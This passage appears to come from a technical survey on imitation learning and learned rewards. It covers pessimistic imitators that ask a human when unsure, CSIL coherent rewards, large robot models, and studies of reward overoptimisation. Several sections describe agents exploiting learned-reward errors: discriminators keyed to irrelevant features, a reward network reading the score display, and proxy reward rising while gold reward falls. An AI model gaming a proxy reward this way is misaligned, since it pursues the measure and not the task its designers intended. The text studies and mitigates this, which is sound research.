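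Suppose three programs have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The imitator keeps the first two and drops the third because its weight is less than 0.2 times the total. If the first program gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, and the second gives each 0.5, the imitator assigns each action the lower of the two probabilities, which is 0.5 for left and 0.1 for right. The remaining 0.4 is the probability that it asks a person what to do. If the two programs disagree completely in an unfamiliar state, with one giving left a probability of 1 and the other giving right a probability of 1, both actions get zero and the imitator always asks.

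If the program that correctly describes the person is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so an agent with any chance of taking such an action has infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

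To keep the true program in the set forever with 99% probability, $\alpha$ must be below 0.01 times that program's starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a million, that limit is one in a hundred million. With $\alpha$ this small, the imitator also keeps very unlikely programs, and any one of them can block an action.

The main drawback is the vetoes, because someone has to answer the questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed this imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They assume only that the person's policy belongs to a known, countable class of policies, and they prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, even over infinite time. The probability of asking therefore falls towards zero, but the number of questions may still be unlimited. For example, a probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ satisfies the condition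 and leads to about 6,600 questions in the first million steps.

This makes the remedy poorly suited to an agent whose teacher has left. With nobody to ask, the agent can only refuse to act. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call their results "unthinkable in the train-then-deploy paradigm", in which learning stops before the system goes into use.

There is also no practical way to build the imitator yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible programs, but they hesitate to recommend one where a failure could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers all the main possibilities. The ensembles in the door-opening results did not become uncertain enough in unfamiliar states, which is another reason for caution.

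### Replies and related methods

In a forum discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argues that rewards can extend further than examples of behaviour, since a person might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it look unlike anything that person would do. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but say that staying close to human behaviour could limit further improvement.

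In a further reply, a reader compares the silent tutor to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. In both cases, a search finds an extreme result within a small permitted distance. The reader suggests checking text at several scales, including whether a summary of the whole conversation looks normal. The summary "the tutor never spoke" would probably stand out even if each empty message drew only a small penalty. The discussion includes no test of the idea.

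Two other papers develop similar forms of caution. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider estimating, while a system runs, an upper limit on the probability that an action would violate a safety rule. A guardrail could then block the action if the limit is too high. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) present an algorithm that uses several existing models and either produces an output or abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which those are.

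Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on artificial distributions and on image generation. They did not use it to restrain a reward-seeking agent, so its success in those experiments does not show whether the pessimistic imitator works. The algorithm also needs the safe models to assign high probability to some of the same outputs. In unfamiliar situations, separately trained models may have little overlap, and the algorithm would then often abstain.

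## A reward built from the cloned policy's own probabilities

The reward $\ln(p/0.25)$ compares the probability a clone assigns to an action with the 0.25 it would have under a uniform choice among the drone's four commands. This comparison removes the log-probability's dependence on units. More fundamentally, the reward can be derived from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) showed in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*. In their method, CSIL, an engineer clones the teacher once, then uses the clone both as the agent's starting policy and to compute its reward.

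An agent that starts as a good clone often loses the cloned skill soon after reinforcement learning begins, and this method addresses that problem. The critic, which estimates returns, starts with random values, as does the reward in adversarial methods such as GAIL. The agent's first updates, based on these values, move it away from the teacher's behaviour, so it has to relearn the task. Watson and colleagues saw this happen when they started two rival methods, IQLearn and PPIL, from clones. They wanted a reward for which the clone is already the best policy, a property they call coherence.

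### Inverting the policy update

Suppose an agent maximises its expected $Q(s,a)$ minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence of its policy from a prior policy $p$. The prior describes how the agent would act without any demonstrations, and CSIL's reward uses a uniform one. The best policy in each state is then

$$\pi(a|s) = p(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a p(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha} .$$

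Actions with a higher $Q$ are more likely, and subtracting the soft value $V(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A lower temperature $\alpha$ makes the policy favor high-$Q$ actions more strongly. If left has a $Q$ of 2 and the drone's other three commands have a $Q$ of 0, left gets a probability of 0.71 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

Reinforcement learning normally estimates $Q$ and computes the policy from it. Watson and colleagues go the other way. They already have a policy, from cloning, and solve for $Q$:

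$$Q(s,a) = \alpha \ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)} + V(s) .$$

In the example with $\alpha = 1$, the logarithm is 1.05 for left and −0.95 for each of the other actions, a difference of 2, as expected. The policy alone doesn't determine $V(s)$, because adding the same number to every $Q$ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

$Q$ is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

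$$\alpha \ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s) .$$

An engineer can compute the left side from the clone and the prior. The right side is the unknown true reward plus the discounted change in $V$, a function of the state. Adding this change is potential-based shaping, so by Ng and colleagues' theorem the left side has the same best policy as the true reward. The left side is the coherent reward, and for the drone with $\alpha = 1$ it is $\ln(p/0.25)$.

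Because $V$ accounts for later rewards, the coherent reward can favour a good early action even when the true reward stays at zero until the task is complete.

### Why the clone is already optimal

Let $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ be the clone. An agent with policy $\pi$ earns the coherent reward $\alpha \ln(\pi_{\text{BC}}/p)$ and pays the KL penalty, which averages $\alpha \ln(\pi/p)$ over its actions. The prior cancels, so the agent's average net reward in a state is

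$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[\alpha \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a|s)}{p(a|s)} - \alpha \ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{p(a|s)}\right] = -\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{BC}}) .$$

A policy earns zero in every state where it matches the clone exactly, and less than zero wherever it differs. Its total reward therefore cannot exceed zero, so the clone is optimal whatever the environment's dynamics.

Further training under the same penalty would therefore leave the policy unchanged. CSIL uses a smaller weight on the penalty, $\beta < \alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the clone gives left a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three commands 0.1. Ignoring later consequences, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ has the same probabilities as the clone, while at $\beta = 0.5$ it goes left with probability 0.94.

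The smaller weight also gives an agent that has drifted a reason to return to familiar states, which a clone can't learn to do from recordings that contain no recoveries. At $\beta = \alpha$, the best net reward per step is zero both in this familiar state and in an unseen state where the clone matches the prior. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises this reward to 0.37 in the familiar state but leaves it at zero in the unseen one.

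### The assumption about the teacher

The reward built from the clone's probabilities is a shaped version of the true reward only if the cloned policy is the optimum of the KL-regularised problem for the true reward. This requires the teacher to choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their true $Q$, and the clone to reproduce those probabilities. The algebra works for any policy, so cloning a driver who steers into ditches yields a shaped version of a reward for driving into ditches.

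In the delivery robot example, a confidence bonus could make the teacher's six-step route beat the three-step shortcut, even though shaping cannot change which route is best. This is possible because the teacher, who always takes the longer route, is not optimal for a task reward that penalizes every step. The coherent reward then reflects some other preference, which can outweigh the task reward if $\lambda$ is large. If the teacher had been optimal for the task reward in the required sense, adding $\lambda$ times the coherent reward would multiply the task reward by $1 + \lambda$ and add a shaping term, leaving the best route unchanged.

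Even an ideal teacher's demonstrations reveal only a shaped reward. Watson and colleagues note that recovering the true reward would require demonstrations from two different environments or with two different discount factors. The potential $V$ also depends on how the environment responded during the recordings, so if roadworks later block the teacher's usual street, the coherent reward still rewards turning into it.

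### Zero reward in unfamiliar states

In a familiar state, the coherent reward should be positive for the teacher's action and negative for others. In an unseen state, it should be zero for every action, because the recordings give no reason to prefer one. For example, with the counting clone described earlier and $\alpha = 1$, the command that the teacher chose on all 96 visits earns 1.36 and each other command earns −3.22. Every command earns zero in a state the teacher never met.

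Neural networks don't return to the prior on their own. Rudner and colleagues found that a clone's variance can collapse away from the demonstrations. Watson and colleagues found that ordinary network policies there often push their actions to the limits of the permitted range, and that the coherent reward becomes strongly positive or negative in arbitrary regions. They designed a network called HetStat, for heteroscedastic (its spread varies with the state) and stationary (before training, its predictions have the same spread everywhere). It works in three steps:

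1. Ordinary layers compress the state into a short list of numbers, 12 for simulated walking robots and 48 for manipulation tasks.
2. A layer with randomly initialised weights mixes these numbers and passes them through repeating functions, such as a triangular wave, to produce 256 or more features.
3. The last layer holds a bell curve over its weights, from which the network computes a mean and a variance for each action.

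The repeating functions keep the features about the same overall size however far a state is from the data, and they make the similarity of two states depend on the distance between them. Training narrows the bell curves for the feature combinations in the recordings. A state far from the data produces a different combination, so its prediction stays close to the prior.

HetStat approximates a Gaussian process, the model Rudner and colleagues used, but its size doesn't grow with the number of recordings. In theory, the approximation requires the random weights in the second step to stay fixed, but Watson and colleagues trained them because the clone was otherwise too inaccurate. And if the first step compresses an unfamiliar state into numbers similar to those for recorded states, the network will still make confident predictions there.

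### The algorithm in order

1. **Clone the teacher.** The engineer trains a HetStat policy on the demonstrations and stops early. Longer training makes the predictions narrower, which leaves the agent with too little variety in its actions to explore.
2. **Define the reward.** It is $\alpha(\ln \pi_{\text{BC}} - \ln p)$ with a uniform prior. Setting $\alpha$ to one divided by the number of action dimensions keeps the reward from growing with the number of joints.
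3. **Train the critic on the demonstrations.** It learns the returns that the teacher's recorded actions would earn under this reward, so its first estimates agree with the clone.
4. **Let the agent practise.** The critic and the policy learn from equal shares of demonstrations and new experience. An extra term in the critic's training keeps its estimates nearly flat around the teacher's actions, so that a small change of action doesn't look like an improvement there.

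The practical version uses a different penalty from the derivation. When Watson and colleagues penalised the agent's distance from the uniform prior, its policy diverged during training, so they penalised its distance from the clone instead. The proof that the clone is exactly optimal doesn't cover this change. A policy identical to the clone now incurs no penalty, and a slightly more decisive one can earn more reward.

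The method also keeps adjusting the reward during practice, raising it on the teacher's state-action pairs and lowering it on the agent's. This removes accidental rewards in strange states and needs no further input from the teacher, but the predictor is no longer frozen. The adjustment was crucial when there were few demonstrations, so the early results are only partial evidence for a fixed coherent reward.

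### The first experiments

A small grid world shows the benefit over cloning most clearly. It had one starting square, one goal and one forbidden square with a large penalty. Without wind, the clone and CSIL both matched the teacher. Watson and colleagues then added a constant wind that was absent in training. The teacher's policy scored 0.052, the clone 0.002 and CSIL 0.044, about the same as GAIL's 0.043.

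When the demonstrations came from trained agents, CSIL performed about as well as the best rival methods on standard simulated walking robots and much better than the adversarial methods at controlling a five-fingered hand. It struggled with a humanoid robot, even with 200 demonstrations, because the cloned policy was poor.

When CSIL learned from human demonstrations of lifting, placing and fitting objects, it showed the bias toward long episodes that Kostrikov and colleagues had described, because its rewards were mostly positive and success ended the episode. Watson and colleagues subtracted the reward's upper limit, which made the reward at every step negative. CSIL then solved the tasks with up to 200 demonstrations when it had direct measurements of the objects' positions, but it solved only the simpler tasks from camera images.

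Because the subtraction penalizes each step and success ends the episode, the agent has an incentive to succeed quickly that didn't come from the teacher. The shifted reward did as well as or better than a constant penalty per step, especially with few demonstrations, so the clone's probabilities still help.

### Improving a large robot model

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), Scherer, Watson and colleagues applied the method to pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that produces robot movements from camera images and language. They first trained it by cloning 200 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks. For five of the tasks, software had generated the 200 demonstrations from 10 source recordings.

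Reinforcement learning on all of pi-0.5's billions of parameters would have taken too much compute, so Scherer and colleagues froze the model and trained a small HetStat policy alongside it. The large model plans ten actions at a time, while the small policy reacts at every step. They also gave CSIL a larger image encoder and a more stable critic, and called the result CSIL++.

There are two simple ways to combine the models' actions:

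$$a = a_{\text{large}} + a_{\text{small}} \quad \text{(correction)}, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{\text{large}} + a_{\text{small}}) \quad \text{(average)} .$$

Corrections suit this reward badly, although they are the usual choice. If the teacher moved the gripper by 0.50 and pi-0.5 proposes 0.48, a small policy that learns corrections has to predict the difference of 0.02, which is mostly pi-0.5's own error. Such errors have little pattern, so neither a clone of them nor a reward built from that clone can easily distinguish good behaviour from bad. With averaging, the small policy learns the teacher's whole movement of 0.50.

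Scherer and colleagues compared CSIL++ with methods that learn from sparse rewards for success, including ResFit, which trains a correction policy. They also compared it with XQC, which had the same small policy, cloning stage, KL penalty and starting data but received −1 per step instead of the coherent reward. The table gives median success rates in percent, over five training runs for each reinforcement-learning method.

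| Task | pi-0.5 | pi-0.5, 2,000 demonstrations | CSIL++, average | CSIL++, correction | XQC, average | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84 | – | 96 | 94 | 82 | 96 |
| Coffee | 78 | 90 | 98 | 78 | 5 | 100 |
| Mug Cleanup | 68 | 76 | 80 | 66 | 10 | 94 |
| Threading | 14 | 2 | 92 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Nut Assembly | 22 | 54 | 27 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 98 |

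The paper's abstract claims success of at least 90% on five of the six tasks. Earlier results, with three runs per task, support that claim, but in the five-run results Mug Cleanup drops to 80%, so only four tasks reach 90%.

XQC is the most informative comparison because it differs from CSIL++ almost only in its reward. It finished below the original pi-0.5 on every task, while CSIL++ with averaging matched or beat pi-0.5 on all of them. ResFit beat CSIL++ on Coffee and Mug Cleanup. On Threading, ResFit's median was zero but its upper quartile was 96%, so some runs nearly mastered the task while most learned nothing. CSIL++ seems more reliable than ResFit, but its best runs don't seem to be better.

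Averaging clearly helped on Coffee and Mug Cleanup, but the two versions of CSIL++ were within two points of each other on the other four tasks. The correction version reached only 32% on Threading in the earlier results, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

Some of the improvement may not come from the reward. In the earlier results, XQC with averaging had its best Coffee score, 96%, before any reinforcement learning, when the system was just pi-0.5 averaged with a noisy clone. CSIL++ never beat that score. Threading gives clearer evidence that the reward helps, since XQC never exceeded 4% from the same starting point. There, pi-0.5 usually failed because its path varied too much just before insertion, and CSIL++ learned to line up first.

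Additional demonstrations sometimes help more than practice. With 2,000 demonstrations, pi-0.5 reached 54% on Nut Assembly, twice the CSIL++ result, but only 2% on Threading.

Each simulated run lasted about 500,000 steps, which would take 14 hours at ten steps per second. In the earlier results, CSIL++ with averaging needed only 100,000 steps to reach its best score on Square and Mug Cleanup, but 450,000 on Threading.

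### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, offer a theoretical explanation of why starting from a clone often helps so little. They bound the gap between the teacher's return and the agent's after $K$ rounds of adversarial training. One term in the bound is the reward error,

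$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(V^{\text{teacher}}_{\text{true}} - V^{\text{start}}_{\text{true}}\big) - \big(V^{\text{teacher}}_{\text{initial}} - V^{\text{start}}_{\text{initial}}\big)\Big] ,$$

where each $V$ is the return of the teacher or of the starting policy under the true or the initial reward. It measures how badly the initial reward misjudges the teacher's lead over the starting policy. If the teacher is truly ahead by 10 and a random initial reward rates the two as equal, the error is 10, which adds 0.1 to the bound over 100 rounds. Cloning the policy reduces a separate term and leaves the initial reward random.

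The initial reward can look different from the true one if it is a shaped version of it, because shaping preserves the differences between policies' returns. Xu and colleagues use the identity from CSIL's derivation with $\alpha = 1$ and without the prior. Their episodes have a fixed length, so leaving out a uniform prior only shifts every policy's return by the same constant. If the teacher is optimal in the soft sense, $\ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}$ is a shaped version of the true reward. One round of cloning then provides both the starting policy and the starting reward, $\ln \pi_{\text{BC}}$. Their algorithm, CoPT-AIL, then keeps updating that reward by comparing the agent with the teacher.

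For tasks with a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$, they prove that the reward error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{C\,S A H^2}{K N} ,$$

leaving out logarithms, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $N$ the number of recorded episodes. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the clone and the teacher visit that state. If the clone ends up in a ditch 1% of the time and the teacher one time in a million, $C$ is at least 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for clones that drift, which have the most to gain from further training.

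Xu and colleagues argue that drift does little harm to the reward, because the reward scores each action separately, without running the clone for a whole episode. This argument is convincing for states near the demonstrations, but less so for the states a drifting agent reaches.

The theorem shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Another term in the bound, $\sqrt{SAH^2/N}$, remains after pretraining. With 100 states, four actions and 100 steps per episode, it takes about 40,000 recorded episodes to reduce that term alone to a tenth of the highest possible return, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

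In tests on eight simulated control tasks, agents that started with only a cloned policy learned about as fast as agents that started from scratch. Pretraining the reward as well made learning faster and steadier, which fits the diagnosis. Each result comes from three runs, and the teachers were trained agents, so it is unclear how well the approach works with human recordings.

### What a flawed teacher passes on

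The coherent reward can't provide more information than the clone has learned. With very few demonstrations it gives little guidance, and Scherer and colleagues expect training to become almost as slow as with a sparse reward. CSIL can still succeed from a single demonstration when practice makes up for a weak clone. But when a clone failed despite plenty of demonstrations, as in fitting a square nut from camera images, CSIL failed too. Watson and colleagues also tried to improve clones using only mixed-quality human recordings, without new practice. The clones improved somewhat on the simpler tasks but little on the harder ones.

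Scherer and colleagues warn that the method reinforces a teacher's bad habits, such as hesitation. The smaller penalty weight can even strengthen them. Suppose a teacher paused before grasping an object in 70% of the recordings and grasped it immediately in the rest. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an agent trained under the original formula would pause 84% of the time, if later consequences are left out of the calculation. The same effect suppresses rare slips, so the agent may do slightly better than a teacher who makes infrequent, random mistakes. The deduction for each step may also make the agent faster.

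The coherent reward does not favour strategies that the teacher never used. The delivery robot's shortcut begins at a familiar junction with a turn the teacher never took. That turn earns a negative reward, and without a task reward there is little to offset it.

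## Agents that score well on the surrogate and badly on the task

Engineers usually judge a learned reward by the agent it produces. This can mislead them when the reward and the agent were trained together, because the agent may have learned most of its skill from earlier versions of the reward. A frozen reward predictor has to guide an untrained agent without those earlier versions, through all the states the agent reaches before it becomes competent.

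### A new agent on the same reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested rewards under this condition. They trained a reward alongside one agent, froze the reward, and then trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model learned from preferences between pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, not from recorded actions. A program used the true reward to choose the preferred clip in each pair, so the researchers could also score both agents on the true reward.

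On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the original agent practised between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. At each setting, they trained ten reward models and then trained five new agents on each. The new agents performed worse as the original agents practised more, even though the original agents themselves improved.

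The likely reason is that longer runs collect fewer comparisons of stumbling. Suppose the robot stumbles for its first 300,000 steps. In a run of 1 million steps, a round of comparisons comes every 20,000 steps, so 15 rounds, or 600 comparisons, show stumbling. In a run of 8 million steps, a round comes every 160,000 steps, and only about 80 comparisons show it. The recorded clips are consistent with this. Those from an 8-million-step run clustered at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to good running and then gives poor guidance to a robot that can't run yet.

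The original agent is better protected from the reward model's errors. While it was still unskilled, the reward model was learning mostly from unskilled behavior, and if the agent exploited an error, the next round of clips could reveal it. A new agent has neither advantage. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and in a small gridworld, extra practice by the original agent did not clearly harm new agents.

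A predictor trained on demonstrations is worse off than the 8-million-step reward, since a competent teacher may never stumble. There is some direct evidence that such rewards fail in the same way. *EvIL* (2024) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, and reports that the rewards from modern deep-learning versions "do not admit effective retraining". With a set of fixes called IRL++, new agents trained on the inferred rewards matched the teacher, but retraining could take a great deal of practice. EvIL therefore adds a shaping term, found by evolutionary search, to speed up retraining.

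McKinney and colleagues suggest that Random Expert Distillation, the familiarity reward described earlier, avoids the problem because it needs no original agent. That removes the mismatch between two agents but doesn't supply data about clumsy behaviour.

### Ensembles

The second experiment shows how a design choice can determine whether the new agent fails. A 20-by-20 grid has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and an agent earns more true reward by staying in the lower one. The original agent spent most of its time there, so the comparisons contained little information about the upper room, and a single reward network often wrongly predicted high rewards there. Some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many earned close to no true reward.

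McKinney and colleagues then averaged five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. Every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents' performance hardly changed, so an engineer who tested only those agents would have seen no reason to use an ensemble.

Averaging the outputs of several networks helps because an agent seeks out the largest error, not the typical one. Suppose the best true reward is 10, the upper room has 200 cells, and a network's errors there are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of the 200 errors is typically about 13.7, which is more than the best true reward. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the largest error to about 6.1, which is less than the best true reward.

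Real networks trained on similar data share some errors, which averaging can't remove. Ensembles have also had less encouraging results with demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues' ensembles failed on the door task, and larger ensembles didn't stop Petrazzini and Antonelo's racing car from getting worse. An ensemble is easy to try, but the gridworld result is weak evidence that it will fix a reward learned from human recordings.

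### Irrelevant features in the recordings

A predictor can also tell the teacher from the agent by features unrelated to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues found this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using 100 human demonstrations per task on simulated robot arms. They trained a GAIL discriminator on the robot's observations, including camera images, but not on the person's actions. The agent received no task reward. The researchers measured success separately, giving one point for each step, out of 200, in which the task was complete.

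In one task the arm had to lift a red cube. When the researchers added two irrelevant blocks, the discriminator memorised all the blocks' starting positions in the 100 recordings. It could then identify the teacher perfectly from those positions, without using any information about the lifting. In a control experiment, the agent did much better when training episodes started from block positions copied from the recordings, which supports this explanation.

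This tends to get worse as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can tell the agent from the demonstrator by whether the cube goes up. Once the agent can lift the cube, the remaining differences are increasingly irrelevant to the task, and the reward stops carrying information about it.

Żołna and colleagues combined three remedies:

1. They distorted the images at random, by changing the brightness, cropping, rotating and adding noise, so that exact pictures were harder to memorise.
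2. They ended an agent's episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can go on treating success as a sign of the teacher.
3. They took the first ten frames of the teacher's and the agent's episodes, before either had done anything useful. Whenever the discriminator could tell these frames apart with at least 50% accuracy, they reversed its training on them, which made it unlearn whatever feature it was using.

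The full method is called TRAIL. The table gives approximate scores for lifting the cube, taken from the best point in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods ended episodes early.

| Method | Cube alone | Cube with two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, without image distortion | 115 | 5 |
| GAIL, with image distortion | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL, without image distortion | 165 | 10 |
| TRAIL, with image distortion | 155 | 180 |

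With the extra blocks, neither image distortion nor the early-frame constraint was enough on its own. Stronger general regularisation cannot replace the constraint, because the discriminator must be able to locate the red cube, and a network that can do that can also detect the other blocks.

In another test, Żołna and colleagues gave every frame from the teacher a reward of 1 and every frame from the agent a reward of 0, whatever happened in it. The agents also learned from stored demonstrations, and on the simple task they reached about half of TRAIL's score. An agent's partial success is therefore not evidence that the reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

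These discriminators kept training throughout. A classifier frozen at the start can't learn irrelevant features later, but it may have learned some already. An engineer could apply the early-frame constraint before freezing the classifier. In the hardest lifting task, frames from an agent acting at random worked about as well as early frames, and they are easy to collect while the set-up is still available.

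### What a learned reward attends to

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for irrelevant features by inspecting the reward itself. They trained networks to predict the true reward at each step of a skilled agent's play, which is easier than learning a reward from people's preferences or a teacher's choices. They then measured how much the predicted reward changed when they altered or blurred parts of the image.

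In a simple grid, an agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The reward network seemed to have learned instead to output 1 when no goal is visible and 0 otherwise. The two rules agree during training because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. On hand-made images, the network output about 1 when the goal was deleted, though the agent hadn't reached one, and about 0 when the agent had reached a goal but another was visible in the other corner.

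This wrong rule still trained a good agent in the grid with two goals. It gave a reward of about 0 for standing on one goal and slightly less for standing elsewhere, so covering a goal remained the best choice. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would go straight to it.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the network relied mainly on the score display. When the researchers removed the display, the network's predictions became much noisier, and a new agent trained on them scored 540, compared with 712 with the display. But an agent trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, scoring 934 compared with 1,746. Removing the display seems to have hurt the agents at least as much as the learned reward.

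They recommend removing the score from the screen when testing reward learning. The same precaution applies to recorded actions. In their example, a driver's dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model of the driver may associate braking with the light instead of the road, and hiding the light in the recordings would prevent that. Masking works only for features that someone has thought of, and these experiments didn't train a reward on masked images. They do show that inspection can reveal a suspicious feature but not whether it will make an agent perform badly.

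### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

A reward can also work well with the algorithm its designer used and badly with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this with hand-written rewards in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In their gridworld, food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true score is the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

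They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the true score that the agents accumulated during training. Changing the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this function, the true score totaled about 13,000 at a discount of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8.

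Changing the algorithm had similar effects in a test of 107 reward functions written by experts. One function produced an average total of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the gap narrowed, with totals of roughly 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of those 22, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. Only 14 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was correct in every layout. Most had rated each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how ratings add up over time. Under one expert's reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A confidence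 bonus also rates one step at a time, which causes the loops described earlier.

These rankings mix two effects, because a total over all of training penalises slow learning as well as a bad final policy. The study also covers only one gridworld and no learned rewards. But a learned surrogate has many settings to tune, including its formula, its limits and the surrogate weight, and engineers normally tune them with one algorithm. The obvious remedy is to test the finished reward with a second algorithm and another discount before relying on it. Booth and colleagues suggest that automated methods might work better if they tuned the reward and the algorithm together, but they didn't test this.

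### Proxy against true reward

The standard picture of overfitting to a learned reward comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), where the rewards were again learned from preferences. A language model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and supplied the true, or "gold", reward. Smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices between pairs of answers and served as proxies for that reward. The researchers then optimised a language model against each frozen proxy.

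The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) .$$

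Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the later loss. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. It falls back to 0 at $d = 4$, a divergence of 16.

If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, choosing answers with a higher proxy reward still raises the true reward on average, at half the rate. A fall in the true reward therefore means that the errors have a different distribution or that the agent has found behaviour that the proxy systematically misjudges.

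Larger proxies and more data raised the gold reward that the language model reached. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A KL penalty only made the agent stop sooner on the same gold-reward curve, as early stopping would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

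*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same type of curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

A newer measurement asks how far it is safe to go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also use preferences. They derive a ceiling on the true gain in an idealised model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

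$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}} .$$

$K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and nothing is known about the rest. An agent can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws.

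When $p = 1$, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by 37%. The useful KL budget, which should grow with $\ln(pM)$, increases from about 7 to 13.

The experiments used a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest true reward over a range of $n$. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ fitted these peaks about as well as $\ln M$ did, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990. Growth in proportion to $M$ is clearly ruled out, with an $R^2$ of 0.571. The search stopped at 8,192 answers, a KL divergence of about 8, so it could have missed later peaks for the largest datasets. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training for later work.

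These formulas can't set a stopping point for a reward learned from demonstrations, which contain no comparisons between answers. The nearest equivalent is Petrazzini and Antonelo's racing car, whose performance rose and then fell, and only the true score showed when to stop. The main difficulty with early stopping is that the surrogate reward doesn't indicate this point.

### Retraining on the agent's states, and exploring

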